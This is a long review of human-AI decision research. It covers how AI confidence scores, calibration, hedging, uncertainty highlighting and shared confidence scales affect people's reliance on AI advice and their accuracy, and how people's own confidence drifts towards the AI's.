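In Li and colleagues' second experiment, warning people about a miscalibrated AI did not improve their decisions. Once warned, about three-quarters of the participants with an overconfident or underconfident AI recognised the problem. But they also placed less trust in both its confidence scores and the accuracy of its answers, even though that accuracy was still 70%.

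People who were told that the AI was overconfident followed less of its wrong advice than people who weren't told, but they also rejected more of its right advice. These two changes largely cancelled out, and the gain in accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Telling people that the AI was underconfident did not significantly change any measure of reliance or accuracy, even though people who know that an AI understates its confidence should follow it more.

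One possible reason is that the warning was hard to apply. Its example was an overconfident AI that claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a difference of 20 points. The AI that participants worked with was overconfident by only 10 points on average, so those who took the example literally would have corrected too much.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback on the practice photos, because everyone in it received both. The comparison with people who received neither is also weaker than one within a single experiment, because the researchers ran the two experiments one after the other. Still, the results suggest that recalibrating the score is safer than asking users to correct it after a single warning. They don't show whether people learn the correction with more experience.

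### Could exaggerated confidence help?

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that people can make more accurate decisions when an AI appears more confident than it is. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, the result held across tasks and in simulations. Fregosi and colleagues attribute this effect to known limits in how people interpret probabilities.

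The formula for disagreements shows when this could work. Suppose the AI is right in 70% of disagreements, but the user follows it in only half of them, regardless of whether it is right. She is then right in 50% of the disagreements. If seeing a higher confidence number leads her to follow the AI in 90% of them, she is right in 66%. But if the AI is right in only 40% of the disagreements, the same change lowers her accuracy from 50% to 42%.

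Exaggerating the AI's confidence can therefore help when the AI is usually the better judge and people follow it too rarely. It is likely to do harm when users already choose well, as they may have done in the photo experiment. The overconfident AI in that experiment made people follow more wrong advice than the AI that stated its confidence accurately, but the paper's measure of rejected right advice was almost the same (73.2% compared with 73.0%). The benefit also depends on users believing the stated confidence, so it may disappear once they learn it is exaggerated.

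*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* tested a more systematic kind of adjustment. It uses prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people decide under risk. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. The usual formula for the weight that people give to a probability *p* is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

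where a smaller *γ* means a stronger distortion. With *γ* = 0.71, a value from a survey of people in the United States, a stated 90% has the weight of about 79%, and a stated 10% has the weight of about 17%. The method recalibrates the model and then approximately reverses this distortion, so that a calibrated 79% appears as a little over 90%.

In one experiment, 150 people saw a chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Recalibration alone hardly changed how closely people's ratings followed the model's numbers. Adding the prospect theory correction to the calibrated numbers raised the correlation significantly in both tasks. Reported trust was about the same with and without either adjustment.

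These results don't contradict the harm that Li and colleagues found, because a correlation changes little when all the numbers are too high. If every prediction rose by ten points and people followed the predictions as closely as before, the correlation would be the same. The increase with the correction is also hard to interpret, because the correction spreads out the probabilities in the middle of the range, which can raise a correlation by making the differences between cases easier to see. Most importantly, the experiments did not measure whether people made better decisions.

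Making any such adjustment only to the AI's number creates a problem for a shared confidence scale, because the user would then compare it with her own unadjusted number. Applying the same correction to both numbers would at least keep them in the right order.

### Hedges in a joint task

In conversation, an AI often expresses uncertainty by hedging. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, compared confident answers with answers that began with a hedge. The hedges made people less confident in the answers, and they accepted fewer of them. This helps only if the answers people reject are mostly wrong, so it matters which answers are hedged.

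*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with a puzzle that a person and an AI solve together. The person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and the AI picks one from 24 similar pieces and places it. The person normally can't see which piece it chose. The researchers showed 210 people recorded conversations from such games and asked them to take the person's role. Participants rated how likely the AI was to have chosen the right piece and said whether they would continue or step in, for example by asking the AI to check.

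The AI was right on only about 36% of these moves. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Average rated chance of being right | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 77.6% | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a description of the chosen piece | 67.3% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 56.1% | 73.7% | 36.4% |
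| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 61.5% | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 53.7% | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped because people could compare it with the instruction. Adding well-placed hedges helped further, and people then detected errors about as well as those who could see the board. However, the researchers used the correct answers to put these hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which a real system could not do.

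The more realistic hedges appeared whenever the model's stated beliefs were spread widely enough across the possible pieces. Of the moves with these hedges, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so the hedges were little better than ones placed at random. They still strongly affected what people believed and did. People accepted right moves 49% of the time when they had a hedge, and 87% of the time when the same moves had none.

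Participants made good decisions, meaning they accepted a right move or questioned a wrong one, about 56% of the time with the description alone, 67% with the well-placed hedges and 54% with the model's own hedges. The difference between 56% and 54% is well within chance, but the results show no sign that the model's own hedges helped. People took the uncertainty seriously, which is useful only if the signal behind it distinguishes right moves from wrong ones.

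This task also shows why people can sometimes use an AI's uncertainty better than they did with income profiles or exam questions. Participants knew what the instruction asked for, and they could respond to doubt by asking a question or giving a clearer description, without needing to know a better answer themselves. But they only said what they would do, and their choices had no effect on the game, so a live conversation could turn out differently.

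### Uncertainty in long answers

With a long answer, users also need to know which parts to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of marking uncertainty in long texts, such as biographies and explanations of historical events. One interface labeled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, marked specific words, claims or relations between claims, ranked them by priority, explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check it.

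Eighteen people used both interfaces, with a different text in each. They had to prepare each text for a teammate but could check only five points, for example on Wikipedia or by asking another model.

| Measure | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on points without an error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments about the points checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |
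| Quality of the final note to the teammate, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences were significant except the one in correct judgments. U-Lens helped people find errors and describe what remained uncertain, but the results don't show that they judged the individual claims better. With 18 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a 10-point improvement. People also found U-Lens less demanding and more helpful.

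The comparison shows that detailed guidance can be more useful than a label on each sentence. It doesn't show whether the labels were better than no cues, because nobody worked without them. It also doesn't show which part of U-Lens made the difference, since the ranking, explanations and suggested checks appeared together.

Participants chose the method that U-Lens recommended first in fewer than half of their checks with it, so they were not simply following the system. But six of the 18 worried that concentrating on the marked points broke up their reading or drew their attention away from the rest, and one of them admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully. Readers can thus take a missing mark as a sign that the system is confident, so a developer has to check how often unmarked claims are right as well as how often marked ones are wrong.

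## Does comparing the AI's confidence with the user's improve decisions?

In the main experiment on this question, showing people both their own and the AI's chances of being right raised their accuracy by about four percentage points, but the experiment can't show whether the common scale caused the gain. Comparing the two numbers can mislead a user even when the AI's confidence is calibrated, and combining them sometimes gives a different answer from following the larger one.

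### Two gauges side by side

Ma and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree. They received 293 complete submissions and analysed 289, excluding people who failed attention checks. Participants first gave the 20 answers and edited the rules needed to estimate their correctness likelihood. They then judged 20 more income profiles without learning whether they were right. The AI was right on 14 of these (70%). Its confidence averaged 60% on ten profiles, where it got six right, and 80% on the other ten, where it got eight right.

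The five groups differed in what they saw during the last 20 profiles:

| Group | Help from the AI | Final accuracy | *p*-value against AI confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 72.1% | – |
| AI confidence | Its answer and confidence | 72.0% | – |
| Two gauges | Its answer, a gauge for each party's likelihood, and a sentence naming the likelier party | 75.8% | .078 |
| Adapted order | Its answer, but only after the participant's own if the participant's likelihood was higher | 76.7% | .027 |
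| Adapted recommendation | An explanation of its prediction, with the answer itself only if the AI's likelihood was higher | 75.4% | .078 |

The gauges group was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than the group that saw only the AI's confidence, which is less than one extra right answer in 20. This difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* < .05) after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, which makes the threshold harder to reach. Only the adapted order reached significance. Without that correction, the averages and the variation between people suggest that the gauges' true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about half a point to seven points.

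All three groups that benefited from an estimate of the user's likelihood of being correct did better on average than people alone or the AI alone. Researchers call this complementary performance, and in many experiments people who receive AI advice don't achieve it.

### Where the gain came from

The groups differed mainly on the six profiles that the AI got wrong. On those, people who saw only the AI's confidence agreed with it more often than people with the adapted order (*p* = .017) or the adapted recommendation (*p* < .001), and somewhat more often than people with the gauges (*p* = .07). On the 14 profiles that the AI got right, Ma and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups and the AI-confidence group. People working alone already answered about 80% of those correctly, so there was less room to improve.

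The gauges had their clearest advantage over AI confidence when the AI was wrong but more than 70% confident (*p* = .005). However, only two of the 20 profiles fit this description, and every participant judged the same two, so something peculiar to those profiles could account for much of the advantage. The gauges made no significant difference on the 12 profiles where the AI's confidence was a good guide, meaning that the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence.

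The researchers attribute the small gains partly to overlap between people's mistakes and the AI's. As a rough check using their figures, if people working alone were right on 80% of the 14 profiles that the AI got right, and on 72.1% of all 20, they were right on about 54% of the six that it got wrong. A typical person would then disagree with the AI on about six profiles and be right on about three of them. In the earlier test with 30 people, the estimates favoured the right party in 76.4% of such disagreements, and a 70% threshold on the AI's confidence did so in 66.7%.

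| Way of settling disagreements | Accuracy over 20 profiles |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the party that is right | about 86% |
| Always following the party with the higher estimate | about 79% |
| Following the AI only when it is more than 70% confident | about 76% |
| What the gauges group achieved | 75.8% |
| What the AI-confidence group achieved | 72.0% |

Overlapping mistakes limit the gain, since even perfect choices would leave people at about 86%. But the gauges group also got only about half of the improvement that the estimates made possible.

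### How people used the gauges

At the end of the experiment, participants described in their own words how they had used the two likelihoods. In the gauges group, 32% said they followed whichever party had the higher value. Another 15% made up their own minds first and compared the values only when the AI disagreed, while 10% consulted them only when unsure. A further 17% used the values as a prompt to reconsider their answer, and 25% ignored both values.

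So fewer than half described comparing the gauges directly. The researchers sorted people's own accounts into categories, and these accounts don't show what anyone did on a particular profile.

Seeing that they are more likely to be right than the AI doesn't always stop people from following its answer. When the estimate favoured the participant, the gauges group could see the AI's answer but the adapted-recommendation group couldn't. In these cases, the gauges group did worse than the other group when the AI was wrong and better when it was right.

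Participants found the gauges significantly more complex than the AI's confidence alone, but trust in the AI and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. People given the adapted order were more willing to accept the estimate of their own ability than people who saw it on a gauge.

### The missing test of a common scale

The gauges group received three things that the AI-confidence group did not: their own likelihood of being correct, a common scale for comparing it with the AI's, and a sentence identifying which of the two was more likely to be correct. Any of these could have produced the gain. Participants could follow the sentence without comparing the gauges.

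Plain advice might have worked even without an estimate of the user. By the rough calculation above, a rule that uses only the AI's confidence would reach about 76%, the same as the gauges group. The AI-confidence group saw the number this rule needs but fell well short of 76%. Adding a group that saw the AI's confidence along with a sentence such as "the AI is probably the better guide here" would have shown how much of the gain came from being told whom to follow.

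The adapted groups reached similar accuracy without gauges, so a gain of this size doesn't require a side-by-side display. Their results don't show how much the estimates themselves helped either, because answering before seeing the AI's answer can make people rely on it less, regardless of who is more likely to be right. No group answered first on randomly chosen profiles, so the study can't separate the two effects.

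No published experiment appears to have given participants the same information and varied only whether their confidence and the AI's are on the same scale. In such an experiment, every participant could learn that their own answer has a 65% chance of being right and the AI's has an 80% chance. One group would see both as percentages. Another would see 65% for themselves and four stars for the AI, with a key that defines four stars as 80%. Half of each group would also be told whose answer is more likely to be right, to separate the effect of that advice from the effect of the scale.

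The scale alone probably has a smaller effect than all three additions together, so the experiment would need many participants. If people varied as much as they did in the income experiment, reliably detecting a two-point difference would take more than 300 people per group, compared with the 56 to 59 that Ma and colleagues had.

### Why calibrated confidence can still mislead

Comparing numbers makes sense only if a higher number is better evidence. The 2023 proof by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, mentioned earlier, covers cases where this isn't true despite perfect calibration. It applies to yes-or-no decisions in which the user and the AI each have some confidence that "yes" is right. By their definition, a rational user is never less inclined to say yes when either number is higher.

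In an invented example, a lender has 400 loan applications, and the AI gives half of the applicants a 60% chance of repaying and the other half 65%. The lender knows only what is in the AI's data about the 60% group, so her own feeling about whether they will repay adds nothing. She also knows something about the employers of the 65% group that the data leave out.

| AI's stated chance of repayment | Lender is doubtful | Lender is hopeful | Both together |
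|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 of 100 repay | 60 of 100 repay | 60% |
| 65% | 35 of 100 repay | 95 of 100 repay | 65% |

The AI is calibrated at both levels. The lender would do best to refuse only the applicants she doubts in the 65% group. If a refusal counts as right when the applicant would not have repaid, she would be right in 280 of the 400 cases, or 70%. But she would have to lend to the applicants she doubts at 60% and refuse those she doubts at 65%. If she always treats a higher number as a better sign, the best she can do is refuse everyone she doubts, which is right in only 260 cases, or 65%.

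She could discover the exception from experience, so the argument doesn't prove that a calibrated AI must mislead her forever. But she would find no sign of it in the numbers, and she gets no feedback on the applicants she refuses.

The alignment condition rules out such reversals. If *a* is the AI's confidence in an outcome such as repayment, *h* is the user's, and *Y* = 1 means that the outcome occurs, the condition is

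$$P(Y=1 \mid a, h) \le P(Y=1 \mid a', h') \quad \text{whenever } a \le a' \text{ and } h \le h'$$

In words, the outcome must never be less likely when one party's confidence is higher and the other's is the same or higher. The loan example violates this by 25 points, because doubtful cases at 60% end in repayment 60% of the time, while doubtful cases at 65% do so only 35% of the time. When the condition holds, a user who treats higher numbers as better signs can use at least one of the best ways of deciding.

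A developer can meet the condition through multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately at each level of the user's confidence. Among the cases where the user feels *h* and the AI states *a*, the outcome then occurs with a frequency of exactly *a*:

$$P(Y=1 \mid a, h) = a \quad \text{for every } h$$

This is enough because the chance of the outcome now depends only on the AI's number and rises with it. In the example, the AI's number would be 60% for both cells in the top row, 35% when the lender doubts an applicant in the bottom row, and 95% when she is hopeful about one. She could lend whenever the number is above 50% and make all 280 right decisions.

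The realigned number already reflects the user's confidence, so if she weighs it against her confidence, she counts her own opinion twice. The system also has to know how sure she is before it can state its number, and the developer needs enough past cases at every level of her confidence.

### A test with a card game

In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested these ideas with 703 people who played an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, the game drew one card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the cards, stated the chance that the drawn card was red on a scale from 0 to 100, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's estimate of the same chance and could revise both answers. They won a point, worth 12 pence at the end, for a right guess and lost a point for a wrong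 one.

The researchers controlled alignment by changing which cards participants saw. An AI that states 60% for two piles, one 70% red and the other 50% red, is calibrated across the two. In the misaligned group, the game tended to show too few red cards from the redder pile and too many from the other, so participants could be more confident of drawing red from the pile with less of it. In another group the selection exaggerated the real difference, and in a third it was unbiased. A fourth group saw cards selected as in the misaligned group, but the researchers had realigned the AI's estimates by multicalibration.

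Of the 703 participants, 302 only supplied data for the realignment. The other 401 played in the four groups, and after exclusions based on attention checks, the main comparisons rest on 340 people, as the figures from Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez imply. This table gives the largest violation of the alignment condition in each group and the AI's expected calibration error (ECE):

| Group | Largest alignment error | AI's ECE |
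|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Differences exaggerated | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Misaligned cards, realigned AI | 0.12 | 0.033 |

A developer who looked only at calibration would have preferred the AI in the misaligned group to the AI in the two better-aligned groups.

The researchers checked whether a participant's final guess matched the majority colour of the pile, because an unlucky draw can make even the best guess wrong. They separated rounds in which the first guess matched that colour from rounds in which it did not.

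| Comparison | After a poor first guess | After a good first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Better-aligned groups against the misaligned group | At least 15 points better | 1 and 2 points worse |
| Realigned AI against the misaligned group | 2 points better | 2 points better |

The evidence for the 15-point differences was very strong. The evidence ratio was above 100, meaning that an improvement was more than 100 times as probable as its opposite under the analysis. For the realigned AI, the ratio was also above 100 after good first guesses but only 2.59 after poor ones, which corresponds to a probability of about 72% that realignment helped people correct a poor guess.

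The 15-point difference probably isn't due to alignment alone. In the misaligned group, the selection of cards moved participants' estimates towards the AI's, so when the cards misled them, the AI often favoured the same wrong colour and couldn't correct them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report that the AI and the participant disagreed in more kinds of rounds in the better-aligned groups, which gave people more chances to learn of a mistake.

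The realigned AI offers a cleaner comparison, because both groups saw piles and cards from the same distribution and only the AI's numbers differed. Realignment is also closer to something a developer can do, and it produced a gain of 2 points. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect with finer confidence levels or more data. But to estimate the right number for each level, they used the actual share of red cards in each pile, and few developers have that kind of information. A lender, for example, learns only whether an applicant repaid.

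The best accuracy someone could reach by treating higher numbers as better signs was almost the same in every group, but the accuracy people actually reached differed more, so the limit described by the theory was not what held them back either. Misalignment may have made it harder to find a good way of deciding, even though one existed.

Every group in this game used the same 0-to-100 scale for the AI's confidence and the user's, and the AI's estimates were close to calibrated in all of them. People still benefited from the AI to very different degrees, so a shared scale and a calibrated AI do not guarantee that comparing confidence helps.

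### Choosing one answer or combining both

When the user and the AI disagree, following the surer party ignores everything the other one knows. Combining their judgments uses both. Suppose the AI gives answer A an 80% chance and the user gives answer B a 65% chance, so she gives A 35%. If both are calibrated, the two answers were equally likely beforehand, and the parties' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, the odds multiply:

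$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{0.80}{0.20} \times \frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 2.15$$

Odds of 2.15 to 1 mean that A has a chance of about 68%. Choosing the answer of whoever is more confident also gives A, and with two equally likely answers the two methods always pick the same one. But a user who adopts the AI's 80% will be too sure. Suppose a doctor should start a risky treatment only when a diagnosis is at least 75% likely. If she relied on the 80%, she would start the treatment when she should first order another test.

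Combining also matters when the parties agree. If the user had also favored A, with a 65% chance, the odds would be 4 × 1.86 = 7.4, or an 88% chance. This is higher than either party's estimate because each judgment is separate evidence for A.

The two methods can pick different answers when one outcome is more common. Imagine a set of profiles in which only 25% of people earn more than 50,000 dollars. The user is 65% sure that a person earns less, and the AI is 60% sure that the person earns more. The user has the larger number, so choosing gives "less". But she still puts the chance of the higher income at 35%, which is above the usual 25%, so her judgment is actually evidence for "more". Both estimates already include the base rate, so the combination has to divide it out once:

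$$\frac{0.60}{0.40} \times \frac{0.35}{0.65} \div \frac{0.25}{0.75} \approx 2.42$$

The higher income then has about a 71% chance of being correct, and the less confident party is right more often. Showing the two percentages side by side would have steered the user toward the less likely answer.

With three or more possible answers, the best choice can be one that neither the AI nor the user ranked first. If the AI gives A, B and C chances of 45%, 40% and 15%, and the user gives them 10%, 40% and 50%, multiplying the two probabilities for each answer and rescaling the results to total 100% gives B 57%. But this method requires a probability for every answer, and few users would be willing to give them all.

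### When both make the same mistakes

Assuming that the user's errors are independent of the AI's is a strong assumption. A blurred image or a misleading profile can fool both of them, and then the user's agreement adds less evidence than the multiplication implies. In the income experiment, people's mistakes overlapped with the AI's in this way.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a statistical model that combines two parties' judgments without assuming the judgments are independent. They applied it to 4,800 images, many of them distorted by noise, that people and several image-recognition networks had classified. The model learns from images with known answers how each party's confidence relates to the truth. It also estimates a latent correlation, which is how closely the two parties' underlying scores rise and fall together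 beyond what the right answer explains.

The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person and a network therefore made more independent errors than two people or two networks did, which helps explain why mixed pairs reached high accuracy, especially on very noisy images. But a weak network could cancel this benefit, as a person paired with the old network AlexNet did not always do better than two people.

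A correlation of 0.4 is still enough to change the arithmetic. In a simplified version of such a model, with two possible answers and equally able parties, independent judgments combine by adding their log-odds. With a correlation *ρ*, the sum has to be divided by 1 + *ρ*. The table gives the resulting chance of A when the AI puts it at 80%:

| User's judgment | Independent | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.7 |
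|---|---|---|---|
| 65% for B | 68% | 63% | 61% |
| 65% for A | 88% | 81% | 76% |

With a correlation of 0.4, the user's less confident agreement raises the AI's 80% estimate by barely more than one percentage point. With a correlation of 0.7, it lowers the estimate, because the user is an equally able judge who has much the same evidence and is less convinced.

If the parties differ in ability, shared errors can also make the answer held with more confidence the less likely one. Suppose an AI is right 84% of the time and a user 69% of the time, with a correlation of 0.4. The user is 80% sure of B, the AI is 65% sure of A, and both are calibrated. The same kind of model gives A a chance of about 56%. Because the user is a weak judge, misleading features of the case probably explain much of her confidence, and they would have pushed the AI towards B as well. The AI favours A despite them,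 so its judgement is stronger evidence for A than its 65% suggests.

Steyvers and colleagues prove that a higher correlation between the user's and the AI's errors lowers their combined accuracy only when the ratio of the weaker party's strength to the stronger party's exceeds that correlation. If the weaker party is far behind, software can use its judgments mainly to estimate the shared error and subtract it from the stronger party's judgments. A user comparing two confidence ratings could hardly do this in her head.

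Software can combine the judgments without a common scale. In this study, people rated their confidence as low, medium or high, while the networks gave a probability for every possible label. The model that combined them learned how each kind of rating related to the truth. The pattern of correlations stayed the same when the researchers reduced the networks' probabilities to a few levels like the human ones. A common scale matters only if a person has to compare the ratings or check the result.

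The data contained few judgments from each person, so the method used one set of values for all human participants and would underrate an unusually good user. It produced the combined answers statistically, and the study did not test whether people would accept such an answer or make better decisions after seeing one.

Shared errors are most dangerous when the user and the AI agree, because no disagreement prompts the user to reconsider. Ma and colleagues warn that people who answer first may become very sure when the AI confirms their answer, although both can be wrong. They suggest using the model of the user's decisions to predict when she will agree with the AI. If it predicts agreement and neither is very likely to be right, the system could question her answer instead of confirming it.

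## How do stated confidence and trust change with repeated use?

People who make many decisions with the same partner tend to report confidence levels close to their partner's, and people who work with an AI seem to do the same. Users can also learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence, and a few confident mistakes by the AI can leave them cautious for a long time. After a hundred cases, a user may therefore mean something different by 70% than she did at the start, and may also interpret the AI's 70% differently.

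### Confidence matching between people

Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Dan Bang's team in which pairs of people made perceptual judgments and rated their confidence on a six-point scale. Each partner then saw the other's answer and rating, and the computer took the more confident partner's answer as the joint decision. Partners' ratings were more alike when they worked together than when they worked alone. This confidence matching was stronger when the pairs received feedback.

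Matching confidence suits partners of equal skill because it removes differences in how they use the scale. Suppose two people each independently get a clear view of an image half of the time. Each is right 90% of the time after a clear view and 60% after a poor one, or 75% overall. A computer takes the more confident person's answer and picks at random when they tie. If one person reports 5 or 6 and the other 2 or 3, the computer always takes the first person's answer, so the pair is right 75% of the time. If both report 5 after a clear view and 3 after a poor one, the computer takes the answer of whoever saw more clearly, and the pair is right 82.5% of the time.

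When one partner is more accurate than the other, matching their stated confidence hides the difference. Suppose the stronger partner is right 95% of the time after a clear view and 80% after a poor one, while the weaker partner is right 70% and 55% of the time. On a scale with fixed meanings, the stronger partner would always report the higher number and so make the decision, and the pair would be right 87.5% of the time. If both partners instead report 5 after a clear view and 3 after a poor one, the weaker partner decides whenever only they had a clear view, as well as in half of the ties, and the pair's accuracy falls to about 79%.

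Matching also happens in conversation. Blanchard and colleagues had 105 pairs answer general knowledge questions, sometimes seeing each other's confidence ratings on a screen and sometimes talking. Ratings converged quickly both ways, but convergence predicted gains in accuracy only when the partners couldn't talk. Talking led to the highest accuracy overall, perhaps because people could ask for reasons instead of relying on a number. Earlier work they cite found that the less confident partner usually moves further, so matching can make a pair more confident without making it more accurate.

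### Equal weight for unequal partners

People also tend to give a partner's opinion about as much weight as their own, even when one of them is clearly better at the task. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, found this in Denmark, Iran and China. The bias persisted when participants received explicit feedback about their difference in skill, and when they could earn money for more accurate joint decisions. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that this equality bias may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for hard decisions. These motives may be weaker when the partner is an AI, so results from pairs of people don't show how large the bias would be for a user.

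*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes how information can get lost when partners discuss a disagreement. Each partner seems to convey a single quantity, the strength of their impression divided by how noisy their perception is, and the listener can't separate the two. If a pair adds these quantities with equal weight and their errors are independent, the pair's sensitivity, or ability to tell the images apart, is

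$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the partners' own sensitivities. Two partners with a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. Partners with sensitivities of 1 and 0.3 reach only 0.92, so the better one would do better alone.

Giving partners a ready-made way to state confidence may limit this damage. According to *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, the disadvantage of working with a weaker partner disappeared when experimenters gave pairs a non-verbal system for stating confidence. However, equally skilled partners benefited less from this system than from free conversation.

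### Changes in feeling and changes in reporting

When a person's confidence ratings follow a partner's, the person may feel more or less sure, or may only be reporting differently. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung tried to distinguish the two in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, using experiments with 29 and 59 people. Participants judged which of two boxes held more dots or, in part of the second experiment, which of two images was redder. Their simulated partners were right about 80% of the time, but one partner's confidence averaged about 67% and the other's about 92%. On a third of the trials, participants could look at an easier version of the images before making a final choice. The researchers used whether participants chose to look as a measure of private confidence, because people who feel sure have less reason to look again.

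Every participant did two versions of the task. In one, they got no feedback, and the researchers paid them for right answers and for accurate confidence ratings. In the other, they got feedback on every trial, and the surer partner's answer counted for both partners.

| Version | Reported confidence with the surer partner, in the two experiments | Choice to look again |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 4.5 and 5.7 points higher | Slightly less often with the surer partner |
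| Feedback and joint decisions | 7.4 and 7.5 points higher | No less often with the surer partner |

These shifts were about as large as the roughly five-point difference between people's confidence in their right and wrong answers. In joint decisions, participants seem to have adjusted their ratings so that the same partner wouldn't always decide. When they gave the same rating, they looked again less often with the less confident partner, which suggests they felt surer than they reported. This pattern was significant in both experiments.

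The evidence that people's feelings changed without feedback is weaker. The change in how often they looked again was not significant by itself in either experiment, and the difference between the two versions of the task was significant only in the first experiment.

*Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* reports signs of a private change even when people receive feedback and make joint decisions. In two studies with 12 and 15 people, when a participant's partner was more confident, the participant answered faster but no more accurately, and their pupils were smaller between trials. Pupils tend to widen with uncertainty, but also with effort, surprise and arousal, so this evidence is indirect, and the samples were small.

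### Drift towards the AI's confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether people's confidence also moves towards an AI's. Their 270 participants predicted incomes in three stages of 40 profiles each. They worked alone in the first and third stages and saw an AI's answers and confidence in the second. The AI was right on 80% of its profiles, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants gave their own answer and confidence for every profile, and in the second stage they did so before seeing the AI's. Half of them learned after each profile whether they had been right.

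The researchers measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. The table shows how much it narrowed compared with the first stage, in standard deviations:

| Group | While working with the AI | Afterwards, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 |

All of these changes were significant except the last. Without feedback, most of the drift therefore persisted after the AI was gone. With feedback, the gap no longer differed significantly from its starting value, though a small lasting drift is possible. It made no significant difference whether participants made the final decision, shared it with the AI or only watched the AI decide.

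The experiment had no group that worked with an AI without seeing its confidence. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, so growing familiarity with the task could also have raised their confidence toward its level. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above that level became less sure, but chance fluctuations in ratings would also produce some movement in both directions. The effect of feedback is easier to interpret because the researchers assigned feedback at random.

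For most participants, moving closer to the AI's confidence meant worse calibration. They were right on about 64% of the profiles when working alone, so an average confidence of 80% was too high for them. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, and those closer to its level had a higher expected calibration error. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, and following a less confident AI can improve calibration for people like them.

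Across people, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy also fell, from 0.17 in the first stage to 0.06 and 0.03 in the other two. It was weak from the start, so part of the decline may be chance.

### What drift does to a shared scale

If a user's report copies the AI's, it no longer adds independent information. Suppose the AI gives an answer an 80% chance of being correct, and the user reports 80% only because the AI did. Software that treats the two reports as independent multiplies their odds and gets 94%, but the evidence still supports only 80%.

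Li and colleagues compared averages, so they didn't show that users' confidence matches the AI's on each case before they see it. A shift in a user's average confidence does less harm than case-by-case copying would, since she can still be surer when she is right than when she is wrong. However, it makes any correction based on her earlier reports outdated. Suppose she has been right 75% of the time when she reports 60%. If she later reports 70% on the same kind of case, she is still right 75% of the time, but the old correction will convert her 70% to a figure above 75%.

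Asking for the user's confidence before showing the AI's prevents her from copying it in that case. It doesn't prevent the slower drift over repeated use, because Li and colleagues' participants always reported first and their average confidence still moved. Among participants who made the final decision themselves, average confidence was 7.9 points from the AI's for first answers, but only 3.0 points for final answers, which they gave after seeing the AI's confidence. 88% of those final answers agreed with the AI. A system that needs the user's own judgment should therefore store her first report.

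A rule that automatically follows whichever party is more confident depends heavily on this first report. In the groups where Li and colleagues used such a rule, joint decisions were less accurate for people with a higher calibration error (a correlation of −0.43). Differences in skill may explain part of this correlation, as in Ma and colleagues' experiment on self-confidence.

A developer can reduce the drift by giving users feedback on their own answers and detect it by checking recent confidence reports against outcomes. The developer then needs to refit the correction for the user's confidence, as well as the one for the AI's.

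### Learning to reinterpret the AI's confidence

While users' own confidence drifts, they may also be learning what the AI's confidence means. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people, who each completed 50 trials. On every trial, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

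The AI was right half of the time in all four groups, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each:

| AI's confidence | Typical value when right | Typical value when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
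| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

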